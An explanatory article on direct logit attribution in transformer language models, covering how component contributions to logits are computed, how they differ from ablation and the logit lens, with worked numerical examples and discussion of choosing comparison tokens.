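# Direct logit attribution and the gap between direct and total effects

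## How a transformer builds its prediction, and two ways to measure one part's share

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a technique for working out which parts of a language model pushed it towards a particular next word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. DLA needs only one ordinary run of the model to score every part. But each score covers only what a part contributes directly to the output. It leaves out what the part does through later parts of the model, which can be most of its effect.

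### From text to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It is a decoder-only transformer, a network in which each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the predominant design among leading models, so the same basic layout applies to much newer systems.

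The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every later part of the network adds its output to this vector. Attention heads and MLP layers make most of these additions.

An attention head moves information between positions. At the current position, it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then takes the weighted sum of the residual stream at those positions. It passes the sum through its own matrices and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes one number from the stream, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

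Because every part only ever adds, the stream at the end of the last layer is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{\ell,h} + m^{\ell}\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, $a^{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ added, and $m^{\ell}$ is what that layer's MLP added. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that contributes a vector to this sum, whether a layer, a head, a neuron or the embedding.

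*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads can be listed separately without any approximation. The usual description of a transformer stacks the heads' results together and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum of separate head outputs.

Three steps turn the final stream into a prediction. A normalization layer first rescales the vector. In the LayerNorm version it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scaling and shift; the RMSNorm version, which models such as Llama 2 use, drops the centring and divides by the root mean square. Next comes the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding direction. The dot product of the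 normalized stream with that direction is the token's logit, its raw score. The softmax then turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Attribution uses logits rather than probabilities because converting logits to probabilities involves an exponential. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already contributed. Its contribution to the logit is 2 in either case. The one obstacle is the final normalization, whose divisor depends on the whole residual stream. The usual remedy is to fix that divisor at its value from the actual run.

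### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on direct attribution comes from one kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

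The researchers generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects that are each a single token, so the model gives its whole answer in one prediction. Their main score was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of examples. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because much of the rest went to tokens other than the two names, which the logit difference leaves out.

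In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call IOI one of the most studied tasks in the field, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) still includes it among eleven test tasks. It is popular partly because small models can do it. When Mueller and colleagues let models write out their most probable continuation, GPT-2 Small got 92% right and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 got 99%, while the much larger Llama-3.1 8B got 71%. That ordering probably reflects how larger models tend to continue IOI sentences more than whether they can tell Mary from John.

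Mueller and colleagues warn that repeatedly working on the same tasks can produce methods tuned to a narrow set of inputs, and that GPT-2 Small may rely on different mechanisms from larger models. Researchers therefore need to repeat an IOI finding on ordinary text and in other models before treating it as true of transformers in general.

### Reading off a contribution, or removing it

Suppose GPT-2 Small has just predicted "Mary". How much of that prediction does it owe to one particular head in layer 9?

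Because the residual stream is a sum, direct logit attribution can measure the head's direct contribution to the logit for "Mary". It applies the final scaling to the vector the head added to the stream, then takes the dot product of the result with the unembedding direction for "Mary".

One can also ablate the head, which means removing it, running the model again and measuring how far the logit of "Mary" falls. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods as rival measures of importance. It notes that ablation has a close parallel in neuroscience, and that some researchers have proposed it as the gold standard for evidence in interpretability.

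Rushing and Nanda explain that a component can help the model by directly boosting the correct token or by producing an intermediate result that later components use. Direct attribution measures only the first effect, while ablation measures both. For example, some heads in the IOI circuit mainly affect where later heads attend, so their direct attribution is small however much the model depends on them.

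Researchers often use direct logit attribution, which takes less compute, to choose candidates and then test them by intervening. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, ranks attention heads by projecting their outputs onto the difference between two answers' unembedding directions, then intervenes on the selected heads. It also warns that the scores, individually or in total, may not match the true effect of intervening, because the final normalization and the later layers can respond nonlinearly.

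### What goes in the component's place

Removing a component is less simple than it sounds, because the later layers still expect a vector and the experimenter has to supply one.

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the easiest choice, but zero is an arbitrary value inside the network. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and suggest that later components may depend on a head's average output as if it were a built-in constant.

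*Mean ablation* replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. For IOI, Wang and colleagues took the average over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was carrying but keeps the information that it was carrying a name. An average over the IOI sentences themselves would also have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task.

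*Resample ablation* replaces the component's output with the output it produced on another, unrelated input. The replacement is therefore always a vector that the component actually produces, which an average may not be. However, the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each measurement, and the effect varied substantially from one replacement to the next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation both delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. Ablating a head with either method therefore removes only the part of its output that varies across the reference set.

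*Activation patching* is the same operation with a deliberately chosen replacement. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda describe running a model on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some of its activations with those from "The Louvre is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the language. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component was necessary for the behaviour, while patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

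*Path patching* restricts the replacement to chosen routes through the network. For example, an experimenter can let a head's altered output reach the logits while every later head still receives the original. This can show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B also reads A's contribution and amplifies or cancels it. Ordinary patching doesn't distinguish these cases.

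*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs as decisions that affect what an ablation shows and that researchers often leave unstated. Where in the code a head is zeroed also matters. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a natural way to zero one head, blanking out a slice of the attention layer's output. The layer has already mixed its heads together by then, so the slice contains contributions from all of them. On a copying task, this method's scores had almost no correlation (0.057) with the scores from zeroing the head before the mixing, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. When direct attribution and ablation disagree, the ablation is therefore worth checking before concluding that the attribution is wrong.

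### Where direct attribution came from

The idea grew out of a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. The post named this technique the logit lens. The resulting guesses mostly made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and later ones got closer to the final answer. Given the text "GPT-3, an aut", for example, intermediate layers gave "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive".

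The logit lens shows the running total after each layer, but not which of the many added vectors moved it. The following year, Elhage and colleagues argued that the residual stream is the wrong object to study because it is only a sum, and that one should follow each term to the logits separately. They illustrated this with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. For each token in stretches of the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, they computed how much the head added to the logit of the token that came next. They called this number the "logit effect", and it is the same quantity as direct logit attribution.

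Their setting suited direct attribution because the models had at most two layers and no MLPs, and the analysis ignored normalization. In the two-layer model they analyzed, they held all attention patterns fixed and measured how much the predictions gained from information that one head moved and another then moved again. The gain was small, so scoring each head's output separately missed little. They expected such chains to matter more in larger models.

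Wang and colleagues soon applied the same projection to heads in GPT-2 Small. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still uses the method and credits it to both papers. By 2024 it was standard enough for Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues to describe versions for heads, MLP layers and single neurons in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The terminology is still inconsistent. McGrath and colleagues, for instance, apply the unembedding to one layer's output and call that the logit lens as well.

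### Large contributions that cost little to remove

McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger than the loss from ablation, and the correlation between the two was low. The researchers had expected the loss to be at least as large as the contribution, because removing a helpful component deletes its direct contribution to the answer and may also damage later components that depended on it.

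Rushing and Nanda describe a typical case in which a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Other parts of the model must make up the remaining 0.3.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports something similar for models that must find a relevant passage in a longer text. Some heads contributed heavily to the answer's logit while drawing mostly on text outside that passage, and ablating them left performance near its baseline, no worse than ablating random heads. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study scored the models' written answers, and a logit can drop substantially before the written answer changes.

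The IOI experiments make that explanation less plausible, because they measured the logits directly. Wang and colleagues found the three heads in GPT-2 Small that write most strongly towards the correct name and ablated all three at once. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by 5%.

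## Calculating direct logit attribution step by step

A 5% drop is surprising only if the three heads had made large contributions, so the definition of a contribution matters. Direct logit attribution splits the logit that the model produced for a token into one number per component. Most of the calculation relies on the fact that the dot product of a sum with a vector equals the sum of the separate dot products, and only the final normalization needs care.

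### From the residual stream to a sum of contributions

The model predicts a next token at each position in a text, so the calculation starts from the final residual stream at one position, usually the last. This vector, $x$, is the sum of the component outputs $c_1, c_2, \dots$, counting the embedding as a component. If the model applied the unembedding to $x$ without normalizing it first, the logit of token $w$ would be $x \cdot u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's unembedding direction, and component $i$ would contribute $c_i \cdot u_w$. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) presents the method in this form, leaving out the normalization for simplicity.

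Real models normalize $x$ first. LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{S} + \beta$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $S$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ is a learned gain, $\beta$ is a learned shift, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues noted that everything here except the varying scale can merge into the neighbouring weights, which for the final normalization are those of the unembedding.

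The gain moves over easily. Multiplying the stream by $\gamma$ and then taking the dot product with $u_w$ gives the same number as leaving the stream alone and multiplying $u_w$ by $\gamma$. Centring moves over too: instead of subtracting the stream's mean from the stream, one can subtract from $\gamma \odot u_w$ the mean of its own entries. The shift adds $\beta \cdot u_w$, which differs between tokens but is the same for every prompt. Write $\tilde{u}_w$ for the direction after the first two changes, and $\tilde{b}_w$ for $\beta \cdot u_w$ plus the unembedding's own bias for the token, if it has one. Then

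$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{x \cdot \tilde{u}_w}{S} + \tilde{b}_w = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot \tilde{u}_w}{S} + \tilde{b}_w$$

Each term of the sum is one component's direct logit attribution for token $w$. Using $\tilde{u}_w - \tilde{u}_v$ in place of $\tilde{u}_w$ gives each component's attribution for the difference between the logits of $w$ and $v$. The comparison token $v$ has to be chosen separately.

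Holding the divisor $S$ at its value from the run adds no error to the sum, because the model divided by that value. However, using a term to predict what would happen without the component leads to errors, because removing the component would usually change $S$ as well.

RMSNorm makes the algebra shorter. Besides the centring it drops the shift, as McGrath and colleagues set out for their Chinchilla model, so the direction is just $\tilde{u}_w = \gamma \odot u_w$, and the divisor is the root mean square of the stream's $d$ entries:

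$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}$$

No bias term remains unless the unembedding has one.

*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), an annotated code listing for the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, describes an option that does this folding when the library loads a model. The option moves the gain into the unembedding matrix and the shift into the unembedding's bias.

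The sum must also include the biases inside the network. In models such as GPT-2, attention layers and MLPs add a fixed bias vector to what they compute from the prompt. This vector is part of the layer's contribution but doesn't belong to any single head or neuron, so a breakdown by head or neuron has to list it as a separate term. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) drops the bias vectors instead. This doesn't change the heads' scores, but the remaining terms then add up to the logit minus the biases' contribution.

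Published formulas differ in how much of the normalization they keep. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, use LayerNorm's gain and standard deviation but leave out its centring and shift, which may be why they describe the terms as only approximately rebuilding the logit. The score in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* leaves out the effect of normalization altogether. Dropping the divisor can change comparisons between prompts, but it can't change which of two heads scores higher on the same prediction, because both have the same divisor. Dropping the gain can reorder heads even within one prompt, because the gain stretches some entries of the residual stream more than others.

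### A worked example

This example uses a model with a four-entry residual stream and RMSNorm with a gain of 1 throughout. Its embedding, attention heads A and B, and MLP add their outputs to the stream in that order. We compare the logits of two tokens. The first token's unembedding direction minus the second's is $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, so a component directly favours the first token if it adds more to the first entry of the stream than to the second.

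| Component | Output | Dot product with $(1,-1,0,0)$ | Contribution after dividing by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | $(6, 0, 1, 1)$ | 6 | +2 |
| Head B | $(-3, 0, 0, 0)$ | −3 | −1 |
| MLP | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 1 | +1/3 |
| Sum | $(5, 1, 3, 1)$ | 4 | +4/3 |

The divisor is the root mean square of the bottom row. The squares of 5, 1, 3 and 1 add up to 36, so their mean is 9 and the divisor is 3. The logit difference is $(5-1)/3 = 4/3$, which makes the first token about 3.8 times as probable as the second. The four contributions also add up to 4/3.

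Head A's contribution is larger than the entire logit difference because head B's contribution has the opposite sign. Contributions are therefore clearer here in logits than as percentages of the total, since head A would account for 150%. The embedding contributes zero because it raises the first two entries of the stream equally.

LayerNorm would leave the direction unchanged, because its entries already average zero. The divisor would be the standard deviation of $(5, 1, 3, 1)$, about 1.66, and the contributions would become 0, +3.62, −1.81 and +0.60. The nonzero contributions are all larger in magnitude by the same factor.

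### Splitting heads by source token and MLPs by neuron

An attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, plus the layer's bias if it has one. Each head's output is itself a weighted sum over positions, so it splits further. Write $v_t$ for the value vector that the head computes from the stream at position $t$, $\alpha_t$ for the attention it pays to that position, and $W_O$ for the output matrix that it applies to the total. Since all the steps after the attention weights are linear, the output matrix can go inside the sum. The contribution of source token $t$ through this head is

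$$\frac{\alpha_t \,(W_O v_t) \cdot \tilde{u}_w}{S}$$

Suppose head A attends to two earlier tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their value vectors, after the output matrix, are $(8, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 4, 4)$. The weighted sum is $(6, 0, 1, 1)$, as in the table. The first token accounts for all of head A's +2 attribution, and the second contributes nothing to it despite receiving a quarter of the attention. The attention pattern can't show this because it leaves out what the head copies from each token.

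*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses the split on prompts where a system instruction such as "answer in English" conflicts with a user's request for French. For each head, it adds up the contributions that the tokens of each instruction make to the model's most likely next token. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more by some margin, the method scales up the value vectors of the system's instruction and scales down those of the user's. On the simplest version of one test, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. The result is good evidence that the scores identify useful heads, but weaker evidence that they accurately measure each head's importance, because the edited values also change what later layers receive.

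A "source token" in this breakdown is a position, and by the middle layers the residual stream at that position contains much more than the token itself. For example, in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts that label example sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then ask for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence to the position of the label that follows it. Later heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence's class and copy those labels.

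In such a model, the per-token breakdown would assign a later head's contribution to the positions of the matching "foo" labels. Direct attribution takes the attention weights as given, so it would assign nothing to the pleasant sentences before the labels, even though those sentences are why the head attended to the labels.

MLPs split in a similar way. If neuron $j$ has the output vector $w_j$ and the activation $n_j$ on the current prompt, it contributes

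$$\frac{n_j \,(w_j \cdot \tilde{u}_w)}{S}$$

Suppose the example's MLP has two active neurons. One has activation 2 and output vector $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the other has activation 1 and output vector $(-1, 0, 1, 0)$. Together they write $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, as before, but the MLP's contribution of +1/3 is now the sum of +2/3 from one neuron and −1/3 from the other. A layer's small contribution may therefore be the sum of larger ones that partly cancel.

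The factor $w_j \cdot \tilde{u}_w$ depends only on the weights, so one can compute which tokens' logits a neuron would raise or lower without running the model. The prompt affects only the size and sometimes the sign of the neuron's effect. This does not work for attention heads, because their outputs depend on the value vectors, which vary with the prompt.

The number of terms grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and, by Rushing and Nanda's count, 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. For a 15-token prompt, splitting each head's contribution by source token turns 144 terms into 2,160. The same projection also works for learned features, which researchers train separate networks to extract.

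The embedding's term is easier to interpret than most because its vector depends only on the current token and, in models such as GPT-2, the token's position. Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct path from embedding to unembedding can therefore capture only which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". GPT-2 adds separate vectors for the token and the position, so one can split this term into a part for each.

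### Checking that the terms add up

At any level of detail, the contributions and the bias should add up to the model's actual logit. Gao and Gao checked this on every prompt, using the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities. For single-token labels, this equals the logit difference because log-softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits. The sum differed from the model's own value by an average of 0.045 nats (units of natural log-probability) in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. Errors of this size change the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. Rounding probably explains much of the gap, because the models ran in a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits.

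An error of that size can matter. On prompts with twelve examples, the total that Gao and Gao wanted to explain in Qwen averaged only 0.68 nats, and no single head contributed more than 0.2. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66 and attention in layers 21 to 29 another +0.14, while the late MLPs contributed −0.11. These contributions are large enough to distinguish from the error, but the error might change the ranking of two heads that differ by a hundredth of a nat.

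If the sum is wrong, the code has usually missed a bias, used the wrong divisor or left out a component. A correct sum is little evidence that the explanation is correct, because one could add any vector to head A's output in the worked example, subtract it from head B's, and still get 4/3. Gao and Gao call the decomposition an accounting identity and do not count it as a test of whether the heads they named can do the task by themselves.

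The check also doesn't catch mistakes in reading the results. According to the TransformerLens listing, keeping track of indexes is the biggest source of bugs, and its demonstration appears to contain an indexing bug. The example scores the embeddings and attention layers on "Why did the chicken cross the", with " road" as the answer, which gives an array of 10 components by 7 positions. The code finds the index of the largest entry in the whole array, then uses it to look up a name in the list of 10 components. It prints the sixth name, which is the fourth attention layer. But the sixth entry in the array is the first component at the sixth position, so the largest score belongs to the token embedding, one position before the model predicts "road". Searching only the last position would avoid the problem.

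### How the logit lens differs

The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream after a given layer and shows where the correct answer becomes visible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with direct attribution, which identifies the components that write the answer.

It might seem that subtracting one logit lens reading from the next would recover the contribution of whatever the model added in between. It doesn't, because the two methods use different divisors. Direct attribution divides every component's output by the scale of the final stream. The logit lens, as TransformerLens implements it for a full run, recomputes the scale for each intermediate stream. In the worked example this makes a large difference:

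| After adding | Residual stream | Scale | Logit lens reading | Change in reading | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0.87 | 0 | | 0 |
| Head A | $(7, 1, 2, 1)$ | 3.71 | 1.62 | +1.62 | +2 |
| Head B | $(4, 1, 2, 1)$ | 2.35 | 1.28 | −0.34 | −1 |
| MLP | $(5, 1, 3, 1)$ | 3 | 1.33 | +0.05 | +0.33 |

Head B cancels half of what head A wrote to the first entry, but the logit lens reading falls by only about a fifth because head B also shortens the stream, and the smaller divisor amplifies what is left. The MLP pushes towards the first token but also lengthens the stream by writing to the third entry, so the reading barely moves.

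The methods also differ at early layers. An early logit lens reading shows what the logits would be if the model stopped there, and it can be nonsense because the final unembedding isn't matched to the stream at that stage. Direct attribution measures what an early component actually adds to the final logit, since the component's vector is still one of the terms in the final sum.

An early head's direct contribution may be a poor guide to its function, because the head may affect the logits mainly through later layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* describes the scores as biased for early heads. It addresses this with a variant based on the tuned lens, which learns a translation from each layer's residual stream to the final layer's. This variant no longer measures only the direct contribution.

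### What it costs and what it assumes

Direct attribution needs a single run that saves the components' outputs, and each term then takes one dot product. Splitting a head's contribution by source token also requires the attention weights and value vectors, which the model computes in the same run. Ablating the heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time would take another 144 runs for every prompt. The saving is larger in bigger models. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses direct attribution to avoid separately testing up to 1,024 heads in a Llama model. The method requires access to the model's weights and internal activations, so an outside researcher can't apply it to a model available only through a chat window.

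The derivation also requires an architecture in which components only add to the residual stream, and normalization is applied to the copies that the layers read and once more before the unembedding. GPT-2 and the Pythia models work this way. *Every Component Is a Lookup* notes that the original BERT instead normalizes after each addition, which rescales everything written so far and would require a different decomposition.

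After the unembedding, some models apply a softcap, a nonlinear function that limits how extreme a logit can get. Direct attribution can split the score before the cap but not the final logit. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) left two Gemma-4 models out of a comparison of ways to decompose logits because these models use a softcap.

Fixing the divisor assumes a particular way of dividing credit among components. A component that lengthens the residual stream without changing its direction does not change an RMSNorm model's logits, but it can still receive a sizeable contribution. *READ* (2026), which attributes the decisions of a video model, therefore replaces the fixed direction with one that accounts for this.

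The calculation also treats every later component's output as given, so it attributes the effect to whichever component wrote to the logits last. In Gao and Gao's breakdown, attention in the last six layers of Qwen wrote nearly all of the 0.68 nats, but those layers were largely passing on what heads in earlier layers had collected. Swapping in the outputs of twenty of these earlier heads from a prompt with a different answer alone produced about 60% of the difference between the two prompts.

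## Choosing what to compare a token's logit with

Direct attribution can split the residual stream's projection onto any direction, so the researcher has to choose one. A logit is only meaningful relative to other logits, so the obvious choice, the predicted token's unembedding direction, is usually a mistake. It gives each component's share of that token's logit alone.

### Why a single logit is a poor target

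Suppose a component adds the same amount $k$ to the logit of every token. Every exponential in the softmax grows by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_w+k}}{\sum_v e^{z_v+k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{z_w}}{e^k \sum_v e^{z_v}} = p(w)$$

Direct attribution on the raw logit would credit this component with $k$, although it has not changed the prediction. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes from the same cancellation that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. A small modification to the classifier left its output probabilities unchanged but strongly distorted the heatmaps of important image regions computed from its raw scores.

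Unmodified GPT-2 has a large offset of this kind. *Every Component Is a Lookup* reports raw logits of around −100 for the target token. The researchers traced this number back to the input tokens with AttnLRP, a method whose credits add up to whatever number it starts from. The credits had a negative sum on 99.5% of examples, so they mostly reflected the offset. The researchers then tested the rankings by deleting input tokens. Deleting the tokens ranked most important first should hurt the prediction more than deleting the least important first, but this held for only 6% of examples. A random ranking passes about half the time. When AttnLRP started from a centred logit instead, it passed on 99%.

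The offset also affects ablation. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and the logits move together. If they are all near −100, a slightly smaller divisor can move each of them by several units while barely changing the gaps between them. In some released models, a removal changed the target's raw logit and its lead over its strongest competitor in opposite directions up to 45% of the time.

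### Centring on the whole vocabulary

The simplest correction subtracts the average logit over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z_w - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v z_v$$

For direct attribution, centring the logits means subtracting the average unembedding direction from the direction for $w$. A component that raises every logit equally then scores zero. McGrath and colleagues centred the logits for both direct attribution and ablation, so a shared offset does not explain the disagreement they found between the two.

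The centred logit of $w$ is the average difference between its logit and that of each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, nearly all of those 50,257 tokens are implausible at any given position, but each counts as much as a plausible one. Suppose a component lowers the logits of 40,000 implausible tokens by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its centred contributions to "Mary" and "John" are both +0.80, although the probabilities of both names hardly change.

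### Comparing with one wrong answer

A narrower comparison uses one chosen wrong answer, as the IOI studies do with "Mary" and "John". The result has a simple interpretation in terms of probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p(w) = z_w - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The last term is the same for every token at a given position, so it cancels when one subtracts the log-probability of $b$ from that of $a$:

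$$\log p(a) - \log p(b) = z_a - z_b$$

A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one token's probability to the other's. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-2 Small, after "A report about the Impressionists", assigns "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The ratio is 22, and its logarithm is 3.1, which matches the logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise describes the IOI logit difference as the log-odds between the two names.

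Anything a component does equally to both tokens cancels out of the logit difference. A head that adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" scores zero, even if without that head the model would have continued with "the". Heimersheim and Nanda see this as an advantage for IOI, because it separates choosing between the names from recognizing that a name should come next. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. But it's the wrong measure for explaining why the model produced a name at all.

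A logit difference also doesn't distinguish raising the right answer's logit from lowering the wrong one's. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) faced this ambiguity in *How Language Models Process Negation*, with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They scored components along the difference between the right and wrong answers' unembedding directions. A high score could mean that a component promotes right answers, such as mammals, or that it suppresses wrong ones, such as frogs.

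To tell these apart, they looked separately at the tokens that middle-layer attention most promoted and most suppressed in Llama-3.1-8B, and used another language model to judge which were relevant. It found promoted tokens related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of examples, and suppressed tokens related to the original concept in more than 30%. Promotion looks more common, but the test is loose because an example counted if just one of the top ten tokens at any of nine layers was relevant.

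Patching can produce a related false positive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted prompt usually makes the wrong answer likely, so a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and appear to restore the right behaviour. They recommend checking the two answers separately.

### Comparing sets of answers

Some prompts have many right answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 makes sense. *Every Component Is a Lookup* handles this task by comparing the average unembedding direction of the valid years with that of the invalid ones. For a set $A$ of right answers and a set $B$ of wrong ones, the target is

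$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} z_a - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} z_b$$

This stays linear, so it still splits exactly into components, but it gives every token in a set equal weight. A component that raises the logit of "99" by 1 and lowers that of "33" by 1 scores zero, even if the model gives "33" a much higher probability. The task's original metric added up the probabilities of the valid years and subtracted those of the invalid ones, so it would reflect the change.

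For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures changes in the correct option's logit relative to the mean logit of all four options. Because that mean includes the correct option, the difference is exactly three quarters of the correct option's lead over the mean of the three wrong options. Using either mean therefore ranks components identically, but the resulting values aren't directly comparable in size.

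### Why not use log-probability?

The log-probability of one token seems to avoid choosing a comparison, because the softmax already weighs that token against all the others. The trouble is the term $\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, which does not split into one piece per component. One can only approximate it. If a component makes a small change $\Delta z_v$ to each logit, then

$$\Delta \log p(w) \approx \Delta z_w - \sum_v p(v)\, \Delta z_v$$

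This compares the token with a probability-weighted average over the vocabulary, so plausible alternatives count most. The weights depend on the outputs of all the other components, and the approximation gets worse as the change gets larger. When $w$ already has a probability of 99%, the weighted average nearly equals the logit of $w$, so the score is close to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation. They also note that log-probability can't distinguish a component that raises the logits of both names from one that raises only the logit of "Mary".

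Plain probabilities have similar problems. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that a component that pushes an answer well below average can look like one that leaves it at average, because both probabilities are near zero. It still reports probabilities alongside logits, partly because probabilities separate changes specific to the answer from shifts across the whole vocabulary. The choice of metric can affect the conclusions. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject's name appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

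*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores have no definite meaning until researchers state which model score they are explaining and what they hold fixed. Two attributions for the same token can therefore differ even when both are calculated correctly.

### A different wrong answer can reverse the sign

Imagine a vocabulary of just three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the". A head contributes +2, +3 and −2 to their logits, after division by the frozen scale. Whether it supports "Mary" depends on the comparison:

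| Target | Calculation | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of "Mary" | 2 | +2 |
| "Mary", centred on the vocabulary | 2 − (2 + 3 − 2)/3 | +1 |
| "Mary" minus "John" | 2 − 3 | −1 |
| "Mary" minus "the" | 2 − (−2) | +4 |
| "Mary" minus the average of the other two | 2 − (3 − 2)/2 | +1.5 |

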